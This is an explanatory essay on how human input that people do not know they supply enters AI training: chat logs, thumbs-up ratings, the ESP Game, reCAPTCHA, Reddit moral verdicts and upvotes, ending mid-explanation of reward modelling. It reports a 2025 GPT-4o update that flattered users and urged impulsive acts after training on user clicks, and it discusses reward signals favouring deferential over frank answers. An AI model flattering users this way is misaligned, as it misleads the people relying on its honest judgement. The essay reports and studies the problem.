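# Whose values enter AI models through covertly harvested human input

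## What it means to train a model without knowing it

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, gets its behaviour from examples and judgements that people supply. Some of those people work for the company that builds the model. Many others contribute while doing something else, such as writing on a forum, logging in to a website or talking to the chatbot, often without knowing that they are training a model.

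Suppose a person asks a chatbot how to get a wine stain out of a wool coat, and the answer is about cotton. The person rephrases the question, gets a better answer and closes the window. The person was just trying again, but the company that keeps the log can use the second message as evidence that the first answer was bad. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, started from 300 logged conversations and found 101 places where a user's message judged the chatbot's previous answer. In 37 of them, the largest group, the user was repeating or rephrasing a request. The researchers class this as negative feedback and note that the two tries can form a preference pair, meaning two answers to the same request with one marked as better. This assumes that the second answer was better, and nobody asks the person whether it was.

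Whoever processes the log decides whether the second try counts as a judgement. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a language model sort users' messages from WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations. They counted refined requests, clarifications and complaints as feedback, and together these made up 26.51% of all messages. But they classed a substantial rewording as a new request, with no bearing on the previous answer. So the two schemes could classify the message about the coat differently, one as a complaint and the other as a new question.

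Companies already train models on users' reactions in live products. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the programming tool Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model into training signals and can release a new version of the model as often as every five hours. They report that users sent a "dissatisfied follow-up" 3.13% less often in a test of the method.

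### How human input trains a model

A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training means changing those numbers until the model's output fits something people have supplied.

Most of what people supply is text to imitate. Developers collect it from the web and other sources and train a model to predict how a passage continues. The resulting base model roughly reproduces the style of its sources as well as their facts. Developers then train it on a smaller set of example answers, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes as ideal responses written by humans or existing models. In both steps, the contribution is the wording itself, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar wording.

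A label is a category that a person attaches to an item, such as "bus" for a picture or "spam" for an email. The developer trains a model to put the same label on similar new items. Anyone who has moved an email to the spam folder has probably supplied labels this way.

Comparisons and ratings record which of a model's outputs people favoured, but do not show it what to write. No company can have people judge every answer, so it trains a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) explains how Meta did this for its social chatbots. Paid annotators chose the more engaging of two replies, and Meta adjusted the reward model to give the chosen reply the higher score. A reward model can then score replies that no human has seen. In the next step, as OpenAI describes it, the chatbot writes responses to a prompt, the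 reward signals rate them, and the company adjusts the chatbot so that highly rated responses become more likely. One person's judgement therefore slightly changes how the reward model scores replies, which in turn changes the chatbot's answers to everybody.

Implicit feedback, meaning reactions that users didn't intend as ratings, can be used in the same way. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict whether a user would continue chatting within ten minutes of a reply and whether the user would react with a thumbs-up, then used both predictions to help select replies for further training. Annotators' choices remained the main signal because user behaviour was noisy even after heavy filtering. *Unbiased Reward Modeling* gives a reason for caution besides noise.

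A missing reaction does not show that a user disliked an answer. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a user who is happy with an answer but does not copy it. Somebody always has to guess what a user's action meant before it can be used to train a model.

### Three things a person may not know

A contributor is a person whose actions, choices or words are used to train a model. The collector is the company or other body that records this input and decides how to use it. Input is covertly harvested when the collector uses it for training without the contributor's knowledge. While the contributor works on a host task, such as getting a stain out of a coat, the collector uses that activity to get a hidden task done, such as grading an answer.

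Under this definition, input is covertly harvested if the contributor doesn't know it is used to train a model, whatever the reason. The collector may have concealed the use, buried it in the terms of service or never mentioned it. The definition is based on the contributor's knowledge because what a click can reveal about a person's values depends on what the person thought the click was for, and a help page they never opened doesn't change that. A company that explains its practice on a help page could fairly object to the word "covert", which ordinarily suggests deliberate hiding, but the definition does not assign blame.

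People can be unaware that their behavior is being recorded. A user who leaves to make tea may not suspect that the system can log ten minutes of silence as information about the chatbot's last reply.

Other people know that a company keeps their input but don't know that it trains a model on it. Chatbot users can usually scroll back through their old conversations, so they can see that the company keeps them, but they can't tell from the list of old chats that the company also trains on them.

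Someone who knows both of those things can still be unaware of the effect. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, after adding a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and urged them towards impulsive acts, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company believes that several changes together caused the problem and that the clicks likely made it worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. People who clicked thumbs-up on a kind reply were approving of that reply, and nobody had asked them whether they wanted the model to flatter them.

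Input is covert only if the people who provide it don't know it is used to train a model. People who don't know they are being recorded meet this condition, because they can't know what the collector does with the recording. Knowing about the training but not its effect isn't enough to make input covert. OpenAI did not foresee the flattery either, and if failing to foresee the result made input covert, nearly all training input would qualify, including the work of well-informed professionals. For the question of norms, though, the effect may be what people would most want to know about.

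### Neighbouring practices

In open crowdsourcing, volunteers are told what their help is for. On Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots, people put a question to two unnamed models and rank the answers. WildChat is less open. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) note in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that its users got free access to a GPT model in exchange for their logs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied conversations from Chatbot Arena, and Jin and colleagues studied conversations from WildChat, so neither collection is a clean example of covert harvesting. Still, people can agree to share a log without knowing that a rephrased question in it will count against an answer. The method also works just as well on the logs of people who made no such agreement.

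Paid annotation is usually open too, because annotators are hired to judge outputs. But some of the conversations that Meta's annotators judged came from ordinary traffic on its apps, according to Nie and colleagues. A single training example can therefore combine an annotator's deliberate judgement with the words of a user who does not know about the arrangement.

Surveillance does not always involve training a model. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media posts about harms from AI, includes a post from an employee who learned after a first day at work that an AI system had been recording calls and picking out key words. The employee did not know about the recording, but it counts as covert harvesting only if somebody trains a model on the calls. For Amazon's delivery drivers, surveillance and training are combined. Williams and Miceli (2023), in *Data Work and its Layers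 of (In)visibility*, report that data from the van cameras and the driving app is used both to catch drivers' infractions and to train the technology that catches them. The drivers know about the cameras, but neither their job descriptions nor the consent forms for the cameras describe them as AI trainers.

### Four cases

**A default opt-out mentioned only in the terms.** Under a default opt-out, the collector trains on a person's input unless the person finds and changes a setting. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read 28 documents from six large American developers and concluded that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. The details were often missing from the main privacy policy and appeared instead in sub-policies and help pages. The researchers had to consult six documents for OpenAI alone. The input is covert only for users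 who haven't read the details, because they know that their chats are recorded but not that they are used for training.

How covert the training is therefore depends on how many people know about it. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed 906 British adults in mid-2024 who used chatbots at least weekly. Of these, 53.8% did not know that their data could be used to improve a model, 35.8% knew, and 10.5% did not believe that it happened. Some of the disbelievers may have been right about their own chatbot, since Anthropic, for example, still trained only on the chats of users who had opted in. Awareness may have grown since, but at that time, training on chats unless the user opted out would have been covert for more than half of these users.

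People press a thumbs-up button to send the company an opinion, and many will guess that the opinion helps to improve the product. For them the rating is not covert, even if they don't know what effect it has. Less obviously, the same click can let the company covertly harvest the whole conversation. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that when ChatGPT users who have opted out of training rate an answer, the entire conversation may be used for training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training* states that the company stores the entire related conversation when a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

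A company may scrape a forum post years after it was written. The writer knew that the post was public and would stay there, but training chatbots on such posts may not have been something anyone did at the time. Five of the six developers that King and colleagues examined acknowledge training on publicly available web data, and Google has reportedly licensed posts from the forum site Reddit. Here again, the writer doesn't know about the training until someone reveals it. One person in *Move Fast and Mend Things* was "completely horrified" to have only just found out about a platform's partnership with an AI company. Anything this person posts there after finding out is no longer covert input, although the earlier posts were covertly harvested if the company had already trained on them. Another person in the same study knew enough to try to opt out, but found that the platform had made it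 difficult. That person's messages may still end up in training, in which case the objection would be about lack of consent, not secrecy.

Some data workers are paid to read passages aloud, or to upload selfies and pictures of the rooms they live in. Williams and Miceli report that these workers do not learn what kind of system their data will train. A worker who understands that the recordings are for an AI system knows about the training but not its effect, so the input is not covert. If the instructions ask for ten photographs of a kitchen and never mention AI, the worker does not know about the training, and the input is covert even though the worker is paid.

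### Facts and norms

Much of what people unknowingly supply has little to do with values. In the login test reCAPTCHA, for example, web users typed out smudged words from scanned books. Each word had a right answer, so anyone who could read the language could supply it, whatever their politics, and the collector could catch mistakes by showing the same word to several people.

Asking people which of two answers is ruder calls for a norm, a standard about what is good, fair, polite or allowed. Careful people will disagree, and asking more of them only brings the result closer to the average opinion of whichever group is asked. Retired teachers and teenage gamers might well rank the two answers in opposite order without either group being mistaken. As a rough test, the input carries norms if honest, competent people with different values would give different answers.

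Many image labels, like the transcription of the smudged word, only record what is there, such as a panda rather than an otter. Others also contain a judgment. According to Williams and Miceli, the cameras in the delivery vans can treat a yawn as an infraction. The picture shows that the driver yawned, but somebody made the rule that drivers should not yawn, and a model trained on the picture with the label "infraction" learns both. Labels such as "messy room" or "suspicious person" also combine a description with a norm. The collector's list of permitted labels adds norms of its own, since someone who has to sort portraits into "professional" and "unprofessional" has no way to object to the distinction.

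Text mixes the two even more thoroughly. A forum reply can give the correct size of drill bit and sneer at the person who asked, and a model trained on many such replies may learn to sneer as well as to give the right size. In conversations with chatbots, one user rephrases a question because the chatbot got a date wrong, and another because it was preachy. Praise can also carry a norm. Liu and colleagues found that users tended to praise a chatbot for going along with improper requests that it might have refused. A company that trained on that praise would be training on those users' idea of what a chatbot may do.

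Some researchers hope for this sort of lesson, if not that particular one. Jin and colleagues say AI should learn social norms, among other things, from its conversations with users. If people do not know they are giving the input that shapes a model's norms, whose norms are they?

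## The record of tasks hidden inside other tasks

Computer scientists were getting useful work from people who were busy with something else long before anyone could chat with a model. Inventors published the rules of the early schemes, so we can check what contributors could put into the data. Their contributions usually had very little to do with values, though one picture-labelling game allowed players' values to enter the data more than its rules suggest.

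### Two strangers and a picture

In 2003 software could not tell what most photographs showed, and hiring people to describe them was slow and expensive. Luis von Ahn, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, hoped to get the descriptions from a game instead. In *Labeling Images with a Computer Game*, von Ahn and Dabbish (2004) ask what would happen "if people labeled images without realizing they were doing so" and present the ESP Game as their answer.

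The game pairs two strangers at random and shows them the same picture. They cannot communicate. Each types guesses, and as soon as both have typed the same word, they score and move on to the next picture. They have two and a half minutes, and earn a large bonus if they agree on fifteen pictures. The instructions tell players only to "think like each other", and never ask them to describe the picture. But the picture is all they have in common, so the easiest way to match is to type something about it, and the word they agree on becomes a label. That word is then "taboo", so the next pair to see the picture cannot use it and has to find another.

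In four months, 13,630 people produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 pictures, and 33 of them played for more than 50 hours each. To check the labels' quality, von Ahn and Dabbish showed 20 of the pictures, each with six labels, to 15 people who had never played. On average, these people said they would use about five of the six labels to describe the picture to someone who couldn't see it.

Players tried to score points, and the hidden task was to label pictures for search engines, web filters, screen readers for blind people and computer vision research. This purpose was not secret, and journalists wrote about it. A Science News reporter knew what the inventor wanted from the game and still found it hard to stop playing. But a player who read only the instructions would not have learned about the labelling.

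Google later ran its own version of the ESP Game, as Techdirt reported in *Google Takes On ESP Game, But Needs Some Marketing Help*. Von Ahn went on to design more games. Players of one, Peekaboom, showed computers which pixels in a picture belong to an object, and their input carried hardly any values. In *Peekaboom*, Von Ahn, Liu and Blum call the data a "side effect" of people enjoying themselves.

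### One word known, one word unknown

A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to keep out automated programs, traditionally by asking visitors to type distorted letters. Von Ahn had helped invent it, and he came to regret the time people spent on it. In 2007 his team launched reCAPTCHA, which replaced the random letters with words from old books and newspapers that software had failed to read. *reCAPTCHA*, a 2008 paper in *Science* by von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, describes the procedure.

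One example is the word "morning" on a scanned page. Two text-recognition programs read the page, and the system compares their readings with each other and with an English dictionary. If the programs disagree, or the result is not in the dictionary, the system marks the word as suspicious. It distorts the image of the word, draws a line through it and shows it to somebody trying to do something else, such as open an email account. Next to it is a second word, "overlooks", which the system already knows. The user has to type both and cannot tell which one is the test.

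If the user types "overlooks" correctly, the system treats the user as human and records the other answer as a guess at the unknown word. Each user's guess counts as one vote and each program's reading as half a vote. A spelling needs 2.5 votes to win, so two users who agree with each other and with one of the programs are enough. If both programs misread the word, three users must agree. If the first three do, "morning" becomes a known word that can be used to test other people. When users disagree, the system shows the word to more people. It discards a word as unreadable if six people reject it before any spelling has won.

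Two users' answers were enough to settle 67.87% of the words. In its first year, reCAPTCHA collected answers to more than 1.2 billion puzzles, yielding over 440 million words, or about 17,600 books. To measure accuracy, the researchers had professionals transcribe 50 articles from the *New York Times* archive, the oldest from 1860. reCAPTCHA got 216 of the 24,080 words wrong, an accuracy of 99.1%, while a standard text-recognition program managed 83.5%. The professionals' own first transcription contained 189 errors.

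Here the host task was getting into a website and the hidden task was transcribing print. Carnegie Mellon University announced the purpose at the launch, and von Ahn and colleagues report that some users put up with the puzzles more willingly because they liked helping to digitise books. Yet Yong (2008), in *Using our powers for good*, wrote that most of the millions taking part were "completely unaware" of this purpose. Yong cites no survey for this, but the claim is plausible, since people who want to open an email account rarely read up on the login page.

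Hardly any values entered through the scheme, since every word had a right answer. Users in countries where English is not the native language did slightly worse, passing 92.6% to 96.9% of the time, compared with 97.1% to 97.4% in English-speaking countries, but that difference reflects familiarity with English words. Values could have entered through the choice of which books and newspapers to scan, but users had no part in that choice.

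### From books to street scenes

Google bought reCAPTCHA in September 2009, when it protected more than 100,000 websites, and announced the purchase in *Teaching computers to read* (2009). eWeek's *Google Buys ReCAPTCHA to Improve Security and Book Scanning* reproduces a passage in which von Ahn and a Google product manager wrote that, by typing the words, "crowds teach computers to read the scanned text". Until then, the best-documented product of the puzzles had been digital books, but Google was now also describing the puzzles as a way to teach software.

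Software soon became able to read distorted words, which made them useless as a test. In 2012 Google began to use pictures from Street View, its collection of photographs taken along public roads, and users typed the house numbers they saw. In 2014 it introduced reCAPTCHAv2, which first asks the user to tick a box beside "I'm not a robot" and uses their behaviour and browser data to judge whether that is true. If the result is unclear, it shows a set of pictures and asks the user to select all those with a particular object, such as a street sign.

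Google's use of these answers is less certain than many articles suggest. For years, Google said on its reCAPTCHA website that solving the puzzles helped annotate images and build machine-learning datasets, with better maps as one result. In July 2024, however, a Google spokesperson told the technology news site The Register that all the images in reCAPTCHAv2 are already labelled and that users' input plays no role in labelling them. Both statements can be true if the practice changed in between, but Google has not given a date for any such change.

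The popular account goes furthest beyond the evidence on driverless cars. TechRadar's *Captcha if you can* says that people who pick out street signs play a small part in "piloting a driverless car somewhere". Verdict also lists Google's self-driving car projects among the beneficiaries. Neither article gives a source. The claim is plausible, because the pictures show what a car has to recognise and Google's parent company owns the driverless-car firm Waymo. But no public record shows that an answer from a login page ended up in a car's training data, and the spokesperson's statement contradicts the claim for reCAPTCHAv2.

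Both articles also repeat the claim that reCAPTCHA had digitised the entire Google Books archive by 2011. Von Ahn and colleagues put its speed in 2008 at about 160 books a day, or roughly 175,000 books in three years. TechRadar writes of millions of books, which would have required a pace many times faster.

Even if users' answers did label street pictures at some point, they contained little information about the users' values. Whether the pole counts as part of the traffic light is a matter of convention, and a user who wants to log in will try to guess the convention.

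In *Dark citizen science*, Riley and Mason-Wilkes (2024) compare reCAPTCHA with Galaxy Zoo, a website where volunteers sort photographs of galaxies by shape. In both, large numbers of unpaid people classify images that computers struggle with. But Galaxy Zoo tells its volunteers what the work is for, and they can stop whenever they like, whereas someone who refuses a reCAPTCHA cannot get into the website that uses it.

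### Counting the hours

In *Dazed & Confused*, Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2023) set out to measure how much time people spend on these puzzles. Google's legal team refused them access to its data, so they added reCAPTCHAv2 to a page at the University of California, Irvine, where students create accounts and recover passwords for computer science courses. For about 13 months, they timed everyone who used it. The 3,625 people they could identify did not know that they were in a study, so the study was itself a hidden task. The university's ethics board had approved it, and the researchers told all the participants by email afterwards.

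Ticking the box took 1.85 seconds on average. When a picture puzzle followed, the two steps together took 10.3 seconds. About four in five sessions needed only the box, so the average over all sessions was 3.53 seconds. The participants were mostly students who use the internet every day, so the general public is probably slower.

Searles and colleagues estimated that people have spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA. They assumed a constant 100 million puzzles a day, a figure from a 2010 reCAPTCHA web page. For the five years of word puzzles, they multiplied this by 9.8 seconds, the average time for distorted text in earlier research, and got 497 million hours. For nine years of reCAPTCHAv2, they used their own figure of 3.53 seconds and got 322 million hours. They valued the total at $7.50 an hour, which they gave as the federal minimum wage (it was $7.25), and got $6.1 billion in "free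 wages".

They consider this a lower bound, since the use of reCAPTCHA has most likely grown since 2010. The starting figure of 100 million is doubtful, though, because their introduction gives it as a number of daily users and their calculation treats it as a number of puzzles. In 2008, von Ahn and colleagues had used the same figure for all CAPTCHAs worldwide, when reCAPTCHA averaged about 3.3 million a day.

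According to figures from Searles and colleagues, people spent about 135 million of the 322 million hours on reCAPTCHAv2 just ticking the box, which doesn't label any pictures. The researchers conclude that the true purpose of reCAPTCHAv2 is to collect free labels and tracking data. They infer this from its weak security and the market price of labelled images, but have no direct evidence of what Google did with the answers.

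### Phone calls, scans and delivery vans

Other products, from Google and other companies, collected data on voices and places in a similar way. From 2007 to 2010 Google ran GOOG-411, a free telephone directory service in North America. Callers said the name of a business and a city, and the service connected them. Marissa Mayer, then a Google vice president, told the magazine InfoWorld in 2007 that the company offered the service mainly because it needed speech samples to build speech recognition. Callers looking for a pizzeria were therefore also doing a hidden task, which was to supply a large variety of voices. Anyone who read the interview knew this, but few people read up on a directory service before calling it.

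How a person pronounces "pizzeria" reveals their accent but not their values. Accents still matter, because a speech model trained on one group of callers may understand others poorly.

Niantic, which developed the mobile game Pokémon Go, offered players in-game rewards for filming real places, such as a statue or a mural. In November 2024 it announced that it was using these scans to train a "large geospatial model", which is meant to let machines recognise where they are and what is around them. After press reports that all players had been training an AI, Niantic added that scanning was optional and that walking around with the game did not train a model. In 2025 it sold the game to Scopely and moved the mapping work into a new firm, Niantic Spatial. Players who made a scan knew that they were recording a place for the company, but those who did so in 2021 could hardly have known about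 a model announced three years later. Scans of places such as statues carry hardly any values either.

The cameras in Amazon's delivery vans, which can treat a yawn as an infraction, may also serve a hidden task. The head of Netradyne, which makes them, has boasted that they had recorded 500 million miles of driving and mapped American roads in three dimensions. Williams and Miceli write that people suspect Netradyne of using the recordings to make maps for driverless cars. Here, too, the company has confirmed only the mapping. The drivers are trying to deliver parcels, and neither they nor the firms that employ them have a say in what the maps are for. The road footage contains no judgment about how people should behave, unlike the label that makes a yawn an infraction.

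### Workers who do not know what the work is for

People who label data for a living usually know they are labelling data, but their employers may still hide the client and the purpose. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* draws on a 2023 investigation by the news site The Verge, which interviewed workers in Kenya who took jobs from the platform Remotasks. The workers did not know that Remotasks belonged to Scale AI, a large data company whose clients include OpenAI, Meta and US government agencies. Neither company mentioned the other on its website.

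Some workers also did not know what the labels were for. They picked out pedestrians in videos, marked items of clothing or sorted dialogue into categories, and the projects had names like "Crab Generation" and "Pillbox Bratwurst". The platforms warn workers against revealing much about their work.

A worker who marks pedestrians all day can probably guess that a machine will learn from the labels, so much of this input is not covert in the sense used here. The secrecy still affects what the labels mean, though it matters much less for marking pedestrians than for sorting dialogue. A worker might accept a blunt reply from a tool for programmers and reject the same reply from a chatbot for lonely teenagers, but can't make that distinction when the only information given is the project name "Pillbox Bratwurst".

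The client's instructions also replace much of the worker's judgement. Workers need to know, for example, whether a shirt's reflection in a mirror counts as a shirt, and training courses have given them conflicting answers. An instruction can settle whether a reply is offensive, too. The label then reflects the norm of whoever wrote the instruction, even if a worker in Nairobi attached it.

### Why the expected word wins

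The ESP Game gave its players no such instructions, but it rewarded them for typing whatever a stranger was likely to type. Suppose the picture shows a woman in a white coat. One player takes her for a chemist but thinks most people would say "nurse". That player's best move is to type "nurse", even if they find the assumption irritating. If the partner reasons the same way, "nurse" becomes the label, although neither of them believed it. The label records what players expect each other to type, which may differ from what any of them thinks.

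Researchers noticed early on that this produces dull labels. Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic point out in *Rethinking the ESP Game* that the game encourages "obvious" words, which a program could often have worked out from the labels already there. Bry and Wieser (2012), who wanted labels for works of art, also found in *Squaring and Scripting the ESP Game* that the game tends to produce words for what is on the surface. This is harmless for a picture of a car, but the obvious word for a picture of a person may be a stereotype.

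Taboo words push players past the first obvious answer, but they also show each new pair what earlier pairs typed. Bodoff and Vaknin (2013) argue in *Don't Look Here* that this biases later guesses. Requiring more pairs to agree would not solve the problem. Von Ahn and Dabbish accepted a label as soon as one pair had agreed on it, but allowed for a stricter version that would require forty. The stricter version would remove jokes and accidents, along with any word that only a minority would think of.

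Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish, who designed the ESP Game to get players to label pictures, knew that some labels would be judgments of people. Their 2004 paper, "Labeling Images with a Computer Game", says that a picture of Michael Jackson might have been labeled "superstar" twenty years earlier but "criminal" at the time of writing. (A jury acquitted him in 2005.) They proposed putting old pictures back into the game after some months so that the labels would keep up with the culture. That makes sense for slang, but with a label like "criminal" it means that the database repeats whatever most players currently expect other people to say about a man. They also suggested a game in which players would watch security cameras and report illegal activity, which would have collected the players' ideas of who looks like a criminal.

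Jahna Otterbacher's *Crowdsourcing Stereotypes* (2015) compared the words that players of the ESP Game gave to pictures of women with those they gave to pictures of men. She later wrote that the descriptions of women were systematically more subjective and evaluative, in a way that fits common gender stereotypes. "Pretty", for example, is an evaluative word. Because the study used existing labels, she could not control what the pictures showed or find out who had labelled them. Part of the difference may come from the pictures, since photographs of women on the web may be more likely to prompt comments on looks.

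Otterbacher (2018) therefore chose the pictures herself for an experiment in *Social Cues, Social Biases*. She used twelve photographs of bartenders, firefighters and police officers. For each job, the photographs showed a black woman, a black man, a white woman and a white man, each smiling, in uniform and alone. She paid American crowdworkers a dollar per picture to describe them in their own words. Some of the workers also saw three "popular tags", which were "smile", "strong" and "clever" for every photograph. She analysed 1,260 descriptions by white native speakers of English, roughly half of them by women.

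Otterbacher was testing a theory from social psychology, which predicts that people describe someone who fits their expectations in general terms, such as "professional", and someone who doesn't in terms of visible details, such as gloves and a hose. If labels follow this pattern, a model could learn to connect "professional" with white men, even though no single label is false or insulting. Otterbacher found evidence of such biases in the descriptions, and they were stronger when workers saw the popular tags. She concludes that it is "rather easy to sway human judgment".

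Workers in the experiment knew that they were describing people, had no partner to match, and were not paid according to whether they agreed with anyone. A hint about what others had supposedly written still made the bias worse. Players of the ESP Game, by contrast, scored only if they guessed what a stranger would write before time ran out.

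## How people's reactions become a model's norms

Players of the ESP Game unintentionally passed on their views of other people while guessing words. Forum users pass moral judgment deliberately, but for one another, and around 2020 researchers began to train models on these judgments and on forum votes. Companies have since gained a larger source, their chat logs, which record how users reacted to a chatbot's answers.

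### Moral verdicts from Reddit

People describe a quarrel on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers reply with codes such as YTA ("You're the Asshole") and NTA ("Not the Asshole"). Other codes mean that everyone is to blame, that nobody is, or that the reader needs more information. According to *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), the forum grew from 234 posts in 2014 to 134,915 in 2020.

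In *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) turned these verdicts into a dataset. They took posts from November 2018 to April 2019 and used a program to search the replies for the codes. The program counted only direct replies to the post, to keep the verdicts relevant and independent of one another. This gave 626,714 verdicts on 32,766 stories. In one story, the poster had shut the door on a salesperson who hadn't yet spoken, and a friend had called that rude. All seven verdicts blamed the salesperson. The people who wrote them were settling a stranger's argument and couldn't have known from that task that a program would later count their replies.

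In a sample of the data, 54.4% of the verdicts blamed only the other party and 29.8% blamed only the poster. Readers see only the poster's account of each quarrel, so the imbalance may partly reflect how people describe their own behavior. A model trained to predict the verdicts will learn this slant.

Lourie and colleagues had their model predict how people's verdicts on each story were divided, not just which verdict won, because they regarded disagreement as a fact about the community rather than an error in the data. If five people blamed the poster and three did not, the model had to predict that five-to-three split.

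*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) presents Delphi, a model that gives short moral judgments, such as that killing a bear is wrong but killing a bear to save a child is OK. Many situations in its training data came from the forum "Am I the Asshole?", and others came from a confessions forum and the advice column Dear Abby. Forum users therefore influenced which situations Delphi learned about, but paid crowdworkers supplied the judgments, for example that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning.

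Delphi matched the crowdworkers on 92.8% of examples it had not seen before. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to the project, objects that nobody can expect such a model to do more than mimic the population behind its data. Jiang and colleagues accept much of this. They say they want to describe people's moral judgments, not prescribe them, and they warn that a model like Delphi can pick up the crowdworkers' shared prejudices.

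More recently, researchers have used the forum to test finished models. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses 2,939 posts from early 2025, which models were less likely to have seen in training. For one test in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues gave language models 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had blamed. If a model doesn't blame the writer, it counts as sycophantic, meaning that it flatters the user. The readers' verdicts therefore still define the right answer, even where no model trains on them.

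### Upvotes as preferences

Reddit users can also vote a comment up or down. In 2022 researchers released the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which contains 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit forums on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Both comments in a pair answer the same post, and the one with more votes counts as the better answer.

A comment may have more votes simply because it has been up for longer. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains that the dataset therefore includes a pair only if the winner has not been visible for longer than the loser. For example, if someone asks why their bread didn't rise, a comment from noon with 40 votes and one from 9 a.m. with 12 form a pair, but they wouldn't if the vote counts were swapped.

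That rule removes one distortion, but the method still assumes that people generally prefer the comment with more upvotes, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes. Some voters may have upvoted a comment for its joke or political opinion. A model trained on the pairs learns to write what wins votes on that forum, regardless of why people voted for it.

If a pair records only which response won, a win by 13 votes to 12 looks the same as a win by 900 to 12. *VPO* (2024) uses the vote scores to set how strongly the model should favour the winner. It also follows a convention of taking at most five pairs from any post, which keeps busy threads from dominating the data.

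Researchers were still using these votes in 2026. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports training on four of the forums, including baking and philosophy. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) draws on Reddit and on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

Newer methods can work without votes. *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from any text that somebody has posted. A language model writes a question that the text could answer, and the model in training produces several answers. A reward model then scores them with the original text as a reference, and the best and worst answers form a preference pair. In one experiment the texts were book reviews from Goodreads, so a reviewer's warning that a novel drags in the middle could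 help grade answers to a question the reviewer had never seen.

Training on 60,000 texts from a general collection raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 17.11% to 35.93%, after a correction for length. GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge, so these figures reflect another model's ratings and are only indirect evidence that the answers suited the people who wrote the texts.

### From a complaint to a preference pair

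Chat logs contain few explicit ratings, so anyone who wants users' judgments has to look for them in what users type. Jin and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, published a method for doing this in September 2025. They used conversations from WildChat, whose users had agreed to share their logs, so these users are only a proxy for people who don't know their input is being collected.

GPT-4o first sorted the users' messages by comparing two requests from the same user, without seeing the chatbot's answer in between. The method uses the 26.51% of messages that the researchers call "re-attempts with feedback". Another 4.77% repeated a request without adding anything. Only 1.25% expressed praise, since satisfied users often just leave. The rest were opening messages and new requests. Most of the reactions in the logs therefore came from people who had not yet got what they wanted.

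One user asked for a 2,000-word essay on political ideologies and, after receiving an essay, replied "i said 2000 + word". To use this complaint to train Meta's model Llama, the researchers needed an answer to improve. They wanted to avoid training Llama on the output of OpenAI's models, so they removed ChatGPT's answers from the logs and had Llama write replacements. The complaint about length therefore followed an essay that the user had never seen.

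Llama then rewrote its answer in light of the complaint. Its instructions were to follow safety and ethical guidelines "even if the user suggests otherwise", so someone who complained about a refusal might get a politer one but was unlikely to teach the model to comply. A language model also summarised each user's preferences in up to five points, and the researchers attached this "persona" to the training examples.

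The researchers then kept only English conversations and only users with between three and 100 conversations, and they used a language model to select users who gave meaningful feedback. A reward model scored each rewrite and each original against the user's persona. The researchers discarded any rewrite that scored lower than the original, so the model's estimate of what a user would like could override that user's actual complaint.

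The researchers paired each remaining rewrite with the original answer and marked the rewrite as better. They then trained Llama on these preference pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, while a penalty keeps the model close to a frozen copy of its starting version.

OpenAI's model o3 played the user and compared Llama's answers with ChatGPT's original ones. Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons before training and 52.0% afterwards, or 54.9% if it also received the persona. Ten people each judged 50 answers and preferred the trained model to the original Llama 72.6% of the time. The users who had complained were not among the judges, so nobody found out whether they would have liked the new answers.

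Filtering the rewrites increased the gain on conversations with users from 2.5 points to 23.4. Data from 1,268 users also worked better than a similar amount from ten. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, but for those tests the researchers used simulated users who pointed out mistakes in mathematics, so we can learn little from this gain about real people's reactions.

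A second version of the method doesn't require the user to complain. Llama writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model picks the best and the worst for a user with that persona. Its choice can therefore depend on what people said in other conversations.

### How 60% of reactions become 98% of answers

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts scores into probabilities. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then:

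P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded comparisons as closely as possible. Only the difference between the scores matters, and it equals the logarithm of the odds that people prefer A.

Suppose people show a chatbot business plans with a serious flaw. A deferential answer praises the plan, and a frank one points out the flaw. If 60% of reactions favour the deferential answer and 40% the frank one, the gap between their reward model scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At this stage the scores reflect the split accurately, and anyone could work out from them that 40% of reactions favoured the frank answer.

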